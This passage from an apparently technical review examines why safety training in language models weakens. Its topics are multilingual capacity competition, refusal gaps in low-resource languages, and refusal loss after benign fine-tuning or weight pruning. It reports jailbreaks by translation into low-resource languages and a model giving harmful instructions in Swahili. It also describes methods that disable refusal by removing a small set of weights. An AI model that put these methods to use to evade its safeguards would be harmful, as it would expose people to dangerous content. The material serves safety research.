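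They also trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages and counted how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on a single language. A score of zero means the model needed twice as many tokens, so the second language neither helped nor hurt, and a negative score means the languages interfered. Combining these measurements with estimates for other pairs, they found an average score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Sometimes one language helped another without being helped in return. For pairs that interfered in small models, scores moved closer to zero as the models grew, as we would expect if the interference came from a shortage of capacity.

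The law describes an average language under equal sampling, so it doesn't necessarily apply to every mix of languages. English, for instance, loses more than most languages in multilingual training because it gains less from the others than they gain from it.

### Very small networks and other skills

Competition can be much harsher when a network is tiny. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained networks with 1.49 million parameters to turn online spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words. The score was the share of possible corrections a network made, after subtracting the errors it introduced. The average score over ten of the twelve datasets peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell 40%, to 0.191, with all twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 when a network learned only English to 0.088 when it learned all twelve languages.

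In the two remaining datasets, Spanish and Italian, the networks introduced more errors than they fixed, and training on more languages improved their results. Both datasets had very few examples of words that needed changing, about 550 for Spanish and 920 for Italian. As with Swahili, extra languages helped when the network had too little data to learn from.

Rahbar repeated the experiment with the total amount of training data held constant, and the drop grew to 52%. This rules out extra data as the cause, but it also leaves each language with less data, so a larger drop is expected. Even when the total could grow, training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, which allowed up to 58 passes through the English data alone but only about seven through all twelve datasets together. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of fewer parameters per language, less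 practice and interference between representations.

It is less clear how far these results extend to other skills. Wang and colleagues took their gradient test from research on multi-task learning, where Yu and colleagues had found that opposing gradients between dissimilar tasks predict interference, so the mechanism isn't limited to languages. But the loss in performance may well differ in size. Two languages seldom call for different outputs from the same input, whereas helping and refusing are opposite responses to requests that can look much alike, such as how to kill a process on a computer and how to kill a person. A network with ample capacity for both behaviours could still confuse them if its training didn't teach it to tell such requests apart.

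### Safety in languages with little training data

If competition for capacity pushes out safety training, the effect is likely to appear in languages with little training text, since they have the least support in the network to begin with. Refusals are weaker in those languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. The requests got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time in languages with little training data, compared with less than 15% in languages with plenty.

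Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside the models. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of a set of harmful questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers then recorded the models' activations at the last token of each prompt.

For English, they subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is an arrow, r, that points from safe to harmful and that they call the refusal direction. They computed a similar arrow, s, for each African language and measured how much of the English arrow it contained:

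retained signal = 100% × (r · s) / (r · r)

A value of 100% means harmful prompts in another language shift the activations as far along the English direction as harmful prompts in English do. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift in the opposite direction. The table gives results for literal translations at layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

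| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Of the twelve pairs, all but Swahili in Llama kept less than 10% of the English signal, and six were negative. Cultural wording made little difference to this measure. In every model, the directions for the literal and adapted prompts were nearly the same, and both were far from the English direction.

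These numbers measure geometry, and a weak signal doesn't prove that a model will comply. Oppong and colleagues therefore also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal in English or the local language, and the average was about 1%. That figure may exaggerate the safety problem, because the models often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced garbled Amharic script, and a model that can't write coherently can't produce a coherent refusal. At least one failure did concern safety, however, since Mistral answered a harmful request in Swahili with fluent instructions and had evidently understood the question.

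There is weaker evidence of the same gap in a commercial model. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna notes that this order roughly matches how much text exists in each language. But there were only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers. The English requests were blunt, while the others were placed in stories or cultural settings. The scoring program also looked mainly for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance.

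### Whether safety data was simply missing

A model may refuse weakly in Hausa because it never had training examples of refusals in Hausa, so a weak refusal doesn't show that competition for capacity was the cause. Oppong and colleagues say that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages. They argue that the strong English signal serves as a control because it shows that the models learned to recognise harmful requests. On their account, the models fail to connect other languages to that knowledge. But the English result can't show what would have happened with safety training in Hausa. They concede that they had no suitable comparison language with a moderate amount of text and its own safety training.

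Some evidence favours the missing-data explanation. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier work that found models share a refusal direction across the languages in which they received safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several attempts to supply the missing examples. Lim and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on examples in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, and cut its toxic output by 99%. Zhang and colleagues taught multilingual models to imitate the refusals of an OpenAI model, which made them harder to trick both in languages with a lot of text and in languages with little. Unclear refusals in the training data, however, made the models up to 16.6 percentage points easier to trick.

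Other methods in the same review work without example answers in the target language. Bu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that aligns a model's internal representations of different languages, and safety improved across languages. Liang and colleagues calculated a small change to the weights that moves representations of harmful requests in poorly covered languages towards the region the model already uses for safety in well-covered ones. This reduced successful attacks, with little effect on general reasoning. These results support Oppong and colleagues' view that much of the necessary knowledge is already in the model but poorly connected to some languages.

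Both explanations count against a simple shortage of capacity, because the repairs worked without making the models larger. Capacity could still matter indirectly. If competition during pretraining left a model with a poor grasp of Hausa, refusals learned in English would transfer poorly to Hausa. To test this, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same mix of languages and give half of them safety examples in Hausa. If the small models still refused less in Hausa than in English after that training, while the large ones didn't, capacity would be the more likely cause. None of these studies makes that comparison.

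Adding a language to a finished model can also weaken its existing safety training. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan fine-tuned safety-trained models on new languages, including invented ones, and safety declined even though the data was harmless. Missing safety data can't fully explain why a model loses refusals it already had. The result also doesn't show that the new language used up the model's capacity, since Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken after fine-tuning on ordinary English instructions. In both cases the new data came after the safety training and included no safety data, whereas the 3-billion-parameter models that kept training on their earlier languages recovered after each new language was added.

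## How later training overwrites earlier features

The toy models described so far learn all their features at once. Fine-tuning comes after safety training, so we also need to know how new training affects features a network already has. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) extends the toy model to cover this. In their account, a network forgets because new training changes the arrow φᵢ that represents a feature. The change can reduce the feature's capacity or leave the readout misaligned with the arrow.

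### Rotation, fading and misaligned readouts

Training can change the direction of a feature's arrow, its length, or both. If the arrow turns towards another feature's arrow, the two overlap more and both features lose allocated capacity (a feature's share of a dimension, from 0 to 1).

Masip and colleagues use the word "fading" for an arrow getting shorter. A feature that fades loses capacity only if its arrow already overlaps with another. Suppose two arrows of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, so that each has a share of 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its share falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. If the two had been at right angles, the shorter arrow would have kept its share of 1, and a later layer could have compensated by doubling what it read.

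A network can also forget while every feature keeps its capacity. Suppose training rotated all the arrows in a layer together. The angles between them would not change, so neither would their shares of capacity. But a linear readout takes the dot product of its own direction with the activation, and the old readouts would still point in the old directions. They would misread features that the layer still represented perfectly, and applying the same rotation to the readouts would correct the errors. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses an extreme case of this kind, in which the features stay fixed and only the readout trains.

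Lost capacity is harder to repair. If two features come to point in exactly the same direction, the activation contains only the sum of their values, and no later layer can recover which of them was present. If they overlap only partly, a linear readout can still separate them. For the arrows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the readout (1, −0.58) recovers the first feature and ignores the second, so Masip and colleagues are too strict when they write that a perfect linear readout requires right angles. This stops working once the other features' arrows span the whole layer, as they usually do in superposition, because every linear readout then picks up some of them. A ReLU can still remove much of that interference, but only while few features are present at once.

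### One training step

In the model that Masip and colleagues analyse, a probe w reads the activation h = x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + … and predicts ŷ = w · h. The network first learns an old task with one probe. It then learns a new task with a new probe, using the loss ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct answer. On average, a step of gradient descent on the new task changes the arrow of feature i by

Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼΣᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w

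The symbols have these meanings, with all averages taken over the new task's data:

- η is the step size and w is the new task's probe.
- Σⱼ is an ordinary sum over all features j.
- γⱼ = w · φⱼ is how strongly the new probe currently reads feature j.
- Σᵢⱼ, with two subscripts, is the average of xᵢxⱼ. It is large when features i and j are often active together, and Σᵢᵢ is the mean squared activation of feature i.
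- βᵢ is the average of yxᵢ. It is positive if the feature goes with positive answers, negative if it goes with negative ones, and near zero if the feature carries no information about the answer.

The rule follows from the gradient for a single input, (ŷ − y)xᵢw. Substituting Σⱼ γⱼxⱼ for ŷ and averaging over inputs gives the expression in brackets, which is the prediction error times the feature's value, averaged over inputs. The arrow always moves along w because the gradient for each input is a multiple of w.

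In this example, a single feature has φ = (1, 0), and the old probe, also (1, 0), reads it at strength 1. The new probe is (0.6, 0.8), so γ = 0.6. The mean squared activation is 1, and η is 0.1. If the new task uses the feature with the opposite sign, so that β = −1, the bracket equals 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. φ then moves by −0.16 × (0.6, 0.8) to (0.904, −0.128), and the old probe reads the feature at 0.904. The table compares this with the other cases. Its last column shows what the old probe would read if the new probe stayed fixed and training continued until the bracket reached zero.

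| How the new task uses the feature | β | Arrow after one step | Old readout after one step | Old readout at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the opposite sign | −1 | (0.904, −0.128) | 0.904 | 0.04 |
| Active but uninformative | 0 | (0.964, −0.048) | 0.964 | 0.64 |
| With the same sign | 1 | (1.024, 0.032) | 1.024 | 1.24 |
| Inactive (mean squared activation 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If the new task uses the feature with the opposite sign, the arrow ends at (0.04, −1.28). It is longer than at the start but almost at right angles to the old probe, so the feature remains strong but the old probe barely detects it. If the feature is uninformative for the new task, the arrow ends at (0.64, −0.48) and shrinks to a length of 0.8, because training removes the part that lay along the new probe's direction. Even a feature that both tasks use in the same way causes some error, because the old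 probe's reading of it is now too high.

In real training the new probe moves as well. In the first opposite-sign step it goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.44, 0.8), so the arrow accounts for only part of the adjustment. The change in the old readout also depends on the angle between the probes. With a new probe of (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, the old readout would have stayed at 1 in every row.

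### When an old feature is safe

An old feature is safest when the new task never activates it, because Σᵢⱼ and βᵢ are then zero and its arrow doesn't move. The update is largest when the feature is often active alongside others that the new probe relies on, and the new task needs it with the opposite sign. An uninformative feature gets smaller updates, but the new task's loss doesn't reward the network for keeping it.

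Weight decay is one of several things that can prevent the best case. This common setting shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so even inactive features fade. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) find that weight decay in image classifiers erases what remains of old classes, but also stops the representations of current classes from growing, which would make the old classes harder to separate.

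In language models, weight decay may contribute less to forgetting than the optimiser does. At every position, a language model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training pushes down the probability of every token except the correct one, including tokens that never occur in the new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, point out that the pushes on these absent tokens are tiny but always go the same way. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so these pushes become full-sized steps. When Han and colleagues trained models on Korean text, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models. They also tried turning off weight decay in two of the models, and it made little difference.

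Changes to the output layer probably explain little of the safety loss that Qi and colleagues found after training on Alpaca, which uses ordinary English. When Han and colleagues trained three models on Alpaca, freezing the whole output layer prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two of them and about 12% in the third, which uses the same weights to read and predict tokens. However, they measured forgetting by how well the models predicted text and did not test refusals.

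Most networks also read each layer in many ways at once. With several probes, the update is a sum with one term per probe, and it leaves a feature unchanged only if the feature's arrow is at right angles to every probe. In a layer with m dimensions, p probes can leave as few as m − p dimensions where a feature is safe. The risk is greater in deep networks, where all the earlier layers together determine a feature's arrow. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is then the more likely outcome, because any one layer can weaken a feature, but all of them are needed to preserve its direction.

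### What the toy and vision experiments found

Masip and colleagues trained a network with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five tasks in sequence, with five probes for each task. They measured forgetting as the fraction of its original score that an earlier task had lost by the end of training, averaged across the earlier tasks. Forgetting was close to zero when each task used its own features. When all the tasks activated the same features, forgetting was 0.36 if the old features were uninformative for the new tasks, 0.33 if the new tasks used them with the opposite sign, and 0.21 if the new tasks used them in the same way.

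The largest updates did not cause the most forgetting, though the two values, 0.33 and 0.36, are close. This is probably because a feature with the opposite sign stays in use, while nothing maintains an uninformative one. The four later tasks added 20 new probes, enough to cover all 20 dimensions if the probes are linearly independent.

Masip and colleagues also trained a new linear readout on the final activations to see how much of the forgetting came from a mismatch between the features and the old probes. Where the tasks used the features in the same way, almost all the forgetting disappeared. The features had grown stronger, and the old probes no longer decoded them correctly. Where the tasks used the features with opposite signs, forgetting fell only from 0.33 to 0.16, even though the arrows had become about 44% longer. They attribute the remaining forgetting to a change in how the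 arrows are arranged. A crowded network arranges its arrows so that interference largely cancels, and a conflicting task can force a new arrangement in which the interference no longer cancels for the old task. A new readout may therefore not fully repair the damage, even when the features have kept their capacity.

Extra probes and extra layers both made forgetting worse. The added layers were linear, so they didn't let the network compute anything new, but features shared between tasks lost most of their capacity. Deeper networks showed some forgetting even when tasks used separate features, apparently because the feature vectors grew longer and the old probes no longer decoded them correctly.

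Masip and colleagues looked for the same effects in a more realistic network by training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The network learned two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. Nobody knows such a network's features in advance, so the team used a crosscoder, a second network that learns one list of candidate features for all five stages of training and estimates each feature's arrow at each stage.

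Accuracy on the earlier pairs fell. The overlap between important features hardly changed, but their arrows became shorter. Masip and colleagues then rebuilt the readout for each earlier pair from the current arrows. This restored accuracy for the first pair, dogs and trucks, but barely helped the others, which suggests that fading did more damage than misalignment. Weight decay was off, so it can't have caused the fading. When the researchers repeated the experiment with one output layer for all ten classes, they saw less fading and more overlap, so the kind of damage depends on the set-up.

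This is weak evidence about large models. The network had only six layers, each 128 numbers wide, and the crosscoder only approximates its features. The rebuilt readout would also have failed if the estimated feature directions were wrong. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that in image networks with extensive pretraining, old classes stayed almost completely separable in the features as long as later training included a little old data. Language models are also extensively pretrained, so those networks may be a better guide to them than this small one.

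### Weak features with high overlap

Under the update rule, training can move each arrow independently. But in most networks the arrows all depend on the same weights, so training on one feature can disturb another that isn't present. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) studied a network of this kind. A fixed random network turned lists of features into signals, and a fixed rule gave each list a class label. A trainable encoder then compressed the signals into a few dimensions, and a classifier predicted the labels. Two of the set-ups had 50 features and only nine or five dimensions.

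Wasilewski and colleagues trained the model on a sequence of tasks, each with its own separate set of features. They used replay, so each update mixed new examples with stored examples from earlier tasks. To find a feature's arrow at a given point in training, they fed the encoder a signal that contained only that feature. They recorded the arrow's length, R, and its overlap with the other arrows, S, which is the sum of the squared projections of all the other arrows onto its direction. They then fitted an equation that uses R, S and the time since the feature first appeared to predict how fast R changes.

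Features lost the most strength when they were weak and overlapped heavily with others. Strong features with the same overlap held steady, and some grew, so overlap alone did not cause forgetting. Among features with high overlap, recently learned ones were more fragile than older ones. Rarer features overlapped more, but they also tended to have longer vectors, which helped protect them.

These two measurements determine the allocated capacity from the earlier toy models, C = R²/(R² + S), so a weak feature with high overlap has a small share of a dimension. With S = 1, for example, a feature of length 2 has a share of 0.8 and one of length 0.5 has a share of 0.2. The finding supports the idea that features with little capacity are the easiest to lose, but it also means that strengthening a feature can protect it without adding dimensions.

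R doesn't detect misaligned readouts, because an arrow can keep its length while turning away from the classifier. The coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs, but weak, overlapping features were consistently at risk. All the features were equally rare, so the experiment didn't test what happens to a rare feature among common ones.

Replay matters even more when we apply the result to safety, because ordinary fine-tuning does not replay examples of refusals. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small store of old examples keeps old classes separable in a network's features, but keeping the readout accurate takes a much larger store. Many boundaries can separate a few stored examples, and most of them fit the full range of old data badly. Replay therefore gave some protection to the features that Wasilewski and colleagues followed, which might have faded faster without it.

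### What this predicts for refusal

The results of Masip and colleagues and of Wasilewski and colleagues suggest how refusal might be lost, although neither group tested a safety behaviour. Under the update rule, the features behind refusal should not move if benign fine-tuning never activates them. Refusals do weaken, so either ordinary data activates some of these features or the damage occurs through shared weights. The first explanation is plausible because a feature such as "asks for instructions" is active in requests for both recipes and weapons. An ordinary dataset pairs every request with an answer, so training would push any such feature away from refusal and towards compliance.

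Some training examples should push harder than others against what a model learned earlier. A language model uses one output layer for everything it learns, and Masip and colleagues show that, with the usual classification loss, the pressure on an old answer grows with the probability the model still assigns to it. Training on harmless requests that the model is inclined to refuse should therefore do the most damage, while training on requests it would answer confidently should do little.

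The theory also predicts different symptoms for different kinds of damage. If the readout is misaligned, the model should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, and brief retraining should restore refusals. If the features have lost their capacity, neither should happen reliably. Cao and colleagues found that harmful requests stayed separable in all 138 fine-tuned models, which favours the misaligned-readout explanation.

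Later training can rotate and weaken features in language models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on three harmless tasks in sequence and tracked the refusal direction, which points from harmless prompts to harmful ones. It turned by about 43 degrees and shrank by 28% in Mistral-7B, and turned by about 27 degrees and shrank by 12% in Llama-3-8B. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that this direction also drifted in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, fastest at the start of training.

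But how far the refusal direction moves is a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. Llama's direction moved less than Mistral's, yet its compliance with harmful requests rose more, from 6% to 38%, while Mistral's rose from 52% to 70%. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed example refusals into the training data, the direction turned slightly further in both models, but the models then complied with only about 1% of harmful requests. This fits the theory, in which rotation does harm only if the readout doesn't adjust to it or the features come to overlap more. The refusal direction is an average over many features, so it doesn't measure how much capacity any one of them has kept.

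Wasilewski and colleagues' results suggest that refusal should be most fragile in models whose refusal features are weak and crowded, especially if the model learned them recently. A wider model might keep more of its refusals because its features overlap less, but stronger safety training could give similar protection at the same width. To separate the two effects, researchers could measure the strength and overlap of refusal features in several models, give them the same fine-tuning, and check which measurement better predicts how many refusals each model loses.

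## Whether safety has weights of its own

Behaviours can compete only for the parts of a model they share, so researchers have looked for weights, neurons and directions that serve safety alone. Some have found small sets whose removal disables refusal with little other damage, while others have found that safety and ordinary skills rely heavily on the same parts.

### Weights that matter mainly for safety

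Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights specific to safety. To estimate how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if a weight were set to zero, they multiplied the weight by the gradient of that loss and ignored the sign. They computed the same score on ordinary instructions and selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary use. After they set these weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, the smaller model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

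That small set exists partly because Wei and colleagues excluded weights that were also generally useful. When they removed the top-scoring safety weights without this exclusion, refusal also disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 35%. So many of the weights that matter most for refusal matter for other things too. The overlap was greater in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, than in the feed-forward layers.

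*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a similar separation in a newer Qwen model. Switching off the safety neurons sharply reduced safety, but the model scored 69.2 on a multilingual mathematics test, the same as after switching off random neurons in the same layers.

However, the weights such a search selects depend on which harmful requests the researchers use. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran four published methods on ten datasets each. They scored each method by dividing the number of components it selected with all ten datasets by the number it selected with at least one, so identical selections would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell after the researchers excluded components that ordinary tasks also use. One method,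 which selects whole neurons, fell from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama 2. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the fourth method, which selects layers.

These scores are still far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common. So the methods find something systematic, but not one fixed list of safety weights.

### Producing harm and refusing it

Writing a harmful answer and refusing to write one are different functions, and a model can lose one while keeping the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They disabled refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, collected the harmful answers and scored each weight by its effect on those answers. The sign of the score distinguished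 weights that promote harmful answers from weights that suppress them. They then excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero, which was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

In the hardest of their main tests, the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Removing the selected weights cut the Llama model's harmfulness score by 82% and the Qwen models' scores by 91% and 95%, while lowering scores on a trivia test by no more than five percentage points. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harm depend partly on the same weights.

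The method doesn't isolate every ability so cleanly. When Orgad and colleagues targeted the weights behind factual knowledge, harmful answers got worse roughly in step with trivia scores.

Models without the weights for harmful answers could still refuse, recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Models without the refusal weights could still write harmful answers. Benign fine-tuning can therefore make a model less safe without teaching it anything harmful, by weakening the refusals that held back an existing ability. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the unmodified Llama model scored 0.30 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version without the weights for harmful answers scored 0.04. The gap was smaller in the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.22 unmodified and 0.15 without those weights.

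Refusal itself seems harder to separate from other abilities. Removing refusal weights also made the models worse at recognising and explaining harm. Orgad and colleagues could not remove Llama's ability to recognise harm without lowering its trivia scores and making its writing less coherent. These results fit the earlier suggestion that refusal relies on features that are useful for other tasks.

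Even the weights for harmful answers are not completely separate. Removing them made Llama refuse 70% of harmless requests for financial advice, up from 2%. These weights are also only part of the mechanism, because a model with only these weights doesn't work at all.

The separation seems to develop during safety training. Orgad and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, with refusal disabled. When they removed the selected weights, allowing a loss of up to ten points on the trivia test, harmfulness fell by 39% in the instruction-tuned version and by 94% in the version from the next stage, direct preference optimisation. The two stages differ in more than their safety data, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

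Separation was also clearer in larger models. It was absent in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and strongest in those with 14 and 32 billion. We would expect this if features overlap less in wider models. But the models in this comparison could still refuse, so stronger refusals may explain part of the difference.

### Directions that useful and harmful training share

Safety might instead occupy particular directions in weight space, each spread over many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the finished chat model. They then used singular value decomposition to split the difference into directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The top k directions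 form the columns of a matrix U, and

P = UUᵀ

is a projection, which keeps the part of an update that lies along those directions and discards the rest. If the only direction is (1, 0), for example, the update (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). It keeps 9/25 of its squared length, a share that Ponkshe and colleagues call the energy kept.

They fine-tuned each chat model once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers, then projected both updates onto the candidate safety directions. As controls, they projected the same updates onto directions from a random matrix and onto randomly chosen directions from the alignment change itself. The projections kept about the same energy for both kinds of update and all three sets of directions. If the candidate directions were specific to safety, they should have kept more of the harmful updates than of the mathematics ones.

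The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows how much each model changed when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions, compared with the full update. Mathematics gains are in percentage points on a school-level test, and harmfulness is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths: top directions | Maths: random | Maths: full update | Harm: top directions | Harm: random | Harm: full update |
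|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8 | +4 | +23 | +0.49 | +0.25 | +1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6 | +3 | +14 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3 | +2 | +11 | +0.24 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | +1 | +7 | +0.26 | +0.10 | +0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | +4 | +3 | +10 | +0.60 | +0.17 | +1.67 |

In the two smallest models, the top directions improved mathematics about twice as much as random ones and amplified harmful learning by a similar factor. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is learning. The three larger models fit this less well, because their top directions hardly helped mathematics but still raised harmfulness by between two and a half and eight times as much as random ones. This could be a sign of something specific to safety, or it could reflect the data, since the harmful examples are conversations,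 like much alignment data, and the mathematics problems are not.

The researchers also tried using these directions as a filter. They trained on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then removed the part of the update along the top directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics scores fell faster, so the filter had no advantage.

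A final test compared whole sets of directions. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, their overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For two single directions this is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so directions 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.25. Identical sets score 1, and random sets in d dimensions score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance. If safety had its own directions, we might expect the alignment update and the harmful update to overlap most, because one builds safety and the other destroys it. But the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update.

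### What linear methods cannot detect

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the activations that harmful and harmless prompts produce, and again found that the main directions overlapped. The two sets of activations can still be separable. Suppose every harmful prompt produces the activation (1, 0) and every harmless one produces (−1, 0). Both sets lie along the same line, so their overlap is 1, but a linear classifier separates them perfectly. The overlap is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that harmful requests stay separable after fine-tuning.

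The test can also miss small components. It ranks directions by how much the weights change along them, so a mechanism that depends on 0.001% of the weights may contribute almost nothing to the largest changes. A small change can still matter a lot if it lies in a direction of high curvature.

Finding a compact safety direction is not conclusive either. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) finds that other simple contrasts, such as English against French or questions against statements, also occupy very few directions, so compactness is common among concepts that a model represents linearly. A complicated, non-linear computation spread over many layers could also produce a result that lies along a few directions, and a linear test would detect only the result.

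### Neurons that reasoning and safety share

Training a model to reason better can make it less safe. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Thinking Backfires* that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. They fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems with worked solutions, which raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.3% on average. The rate hardly changed when the training texts contained the same problems but the task was only to copy information.

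To find safety neurons, one study paired each harmful request with a reworded version that the models were sure to refuse. It recorded the outputs of the feed-forward layers for both versions and selected the neurons whose activity rose most with refusal across all the pairs. Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3% on average and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2%. Switching off random neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2% and mathematics accuracy by 7.3%. The selected neurons evidently serve both safety and mathematics, although the random ones are a weak control because they may be less active.

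Yan and colleagues then asked whether this sharing predicts forgetting. They measured how much the neurons' activity shrank on harmful requests during fine-tuning (s) and how much it grew on mathematics problems (m), and combined the two as

reciprocal activation shift = 2sm / (s + m)

This is a harmonic mean, which is large only if both parts are large. With s = 0.2 and m = 0.6, the score is 0.3, and it is zero if either part is zero. The table shows how strongly the rise in harmful answers correlates with this score and with a simpler predictor, the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task.

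| Model | Shift in safety neurons | Shift in random neurons | Change in output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.89 | −0.67 | 0.70 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The shift in safety neurons is the best predictor on average, but this is only modest evidence for competition. The Qwen figure comes from eight checkpoints of one training run, and two quantities that drift during the same run can correlate without affecting each other. The average correlation is 0.54 for growth on mathematics problems alone and 0.08 for shrinkage on harmful requests alone, so most of the predictive power comes from how much the model has learned rather than from the loss of safety activity.

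Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that safety is lost simply because the model runs out of capacity. They rewrote the worked solutions in two versions of similar length, one with careless habits, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, and one without them. In the four models that use all their weights for every token, the careless version raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.9% on average, and the careful version lowered it by 2.9%. If learning mathematics simply displaced safety, both versions should have raised the rate.

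Reasoning may also suppress refusal without overwriting it. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), removing neurons specific to reasoning made two reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, clearly safer, while removing random neurons did not. On this account, the safety mechanism survives but strong activity in the reasoning neurons masks it. But a model that reasons badly may also write fewer usable harmful answers, so a drop in harmful answers doesn't prove that refusal has returned.

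### Necessary weights and shared weights

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a weight can be necessary for safety and also serve other purposes. Suppose one group of weights recognises that a request concerns weapons, and another uses that signal to produce a refusal. The first group also has harmless uses, while the second does little besides produce refusals. Removing either group would stop the refusals. Wei and colleagues' method excludes the first group and finds the second. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the largest changes in the whole model, which would mostly involve weights that also have other uses.

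A model may also have many ways to implement refusal. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained two LoRA adapters for each of eight professional fields, one on the field's data alone and one with safety data mixed in. The adapters trained without safety data complied with about 70% of harmful requests, and those trained with it complied with 1.4%. But the weight change that made the medical adapter safe was nearly at right angles to the one that made the legal adapter safe. If unrelated weight changes can produce the same behaviour, that may help explain why researchers haven't found one stable set of safety weights.

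Fine-tuning can also remove refusals without changing the weights that matter most for them. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest on examples from Alpaca. With ten examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it cut the share from 94% to 89%. Li and colleagues note that two other teams preserved safety by freezing the safety regions they had located, so the result may depend on the method and the training data.

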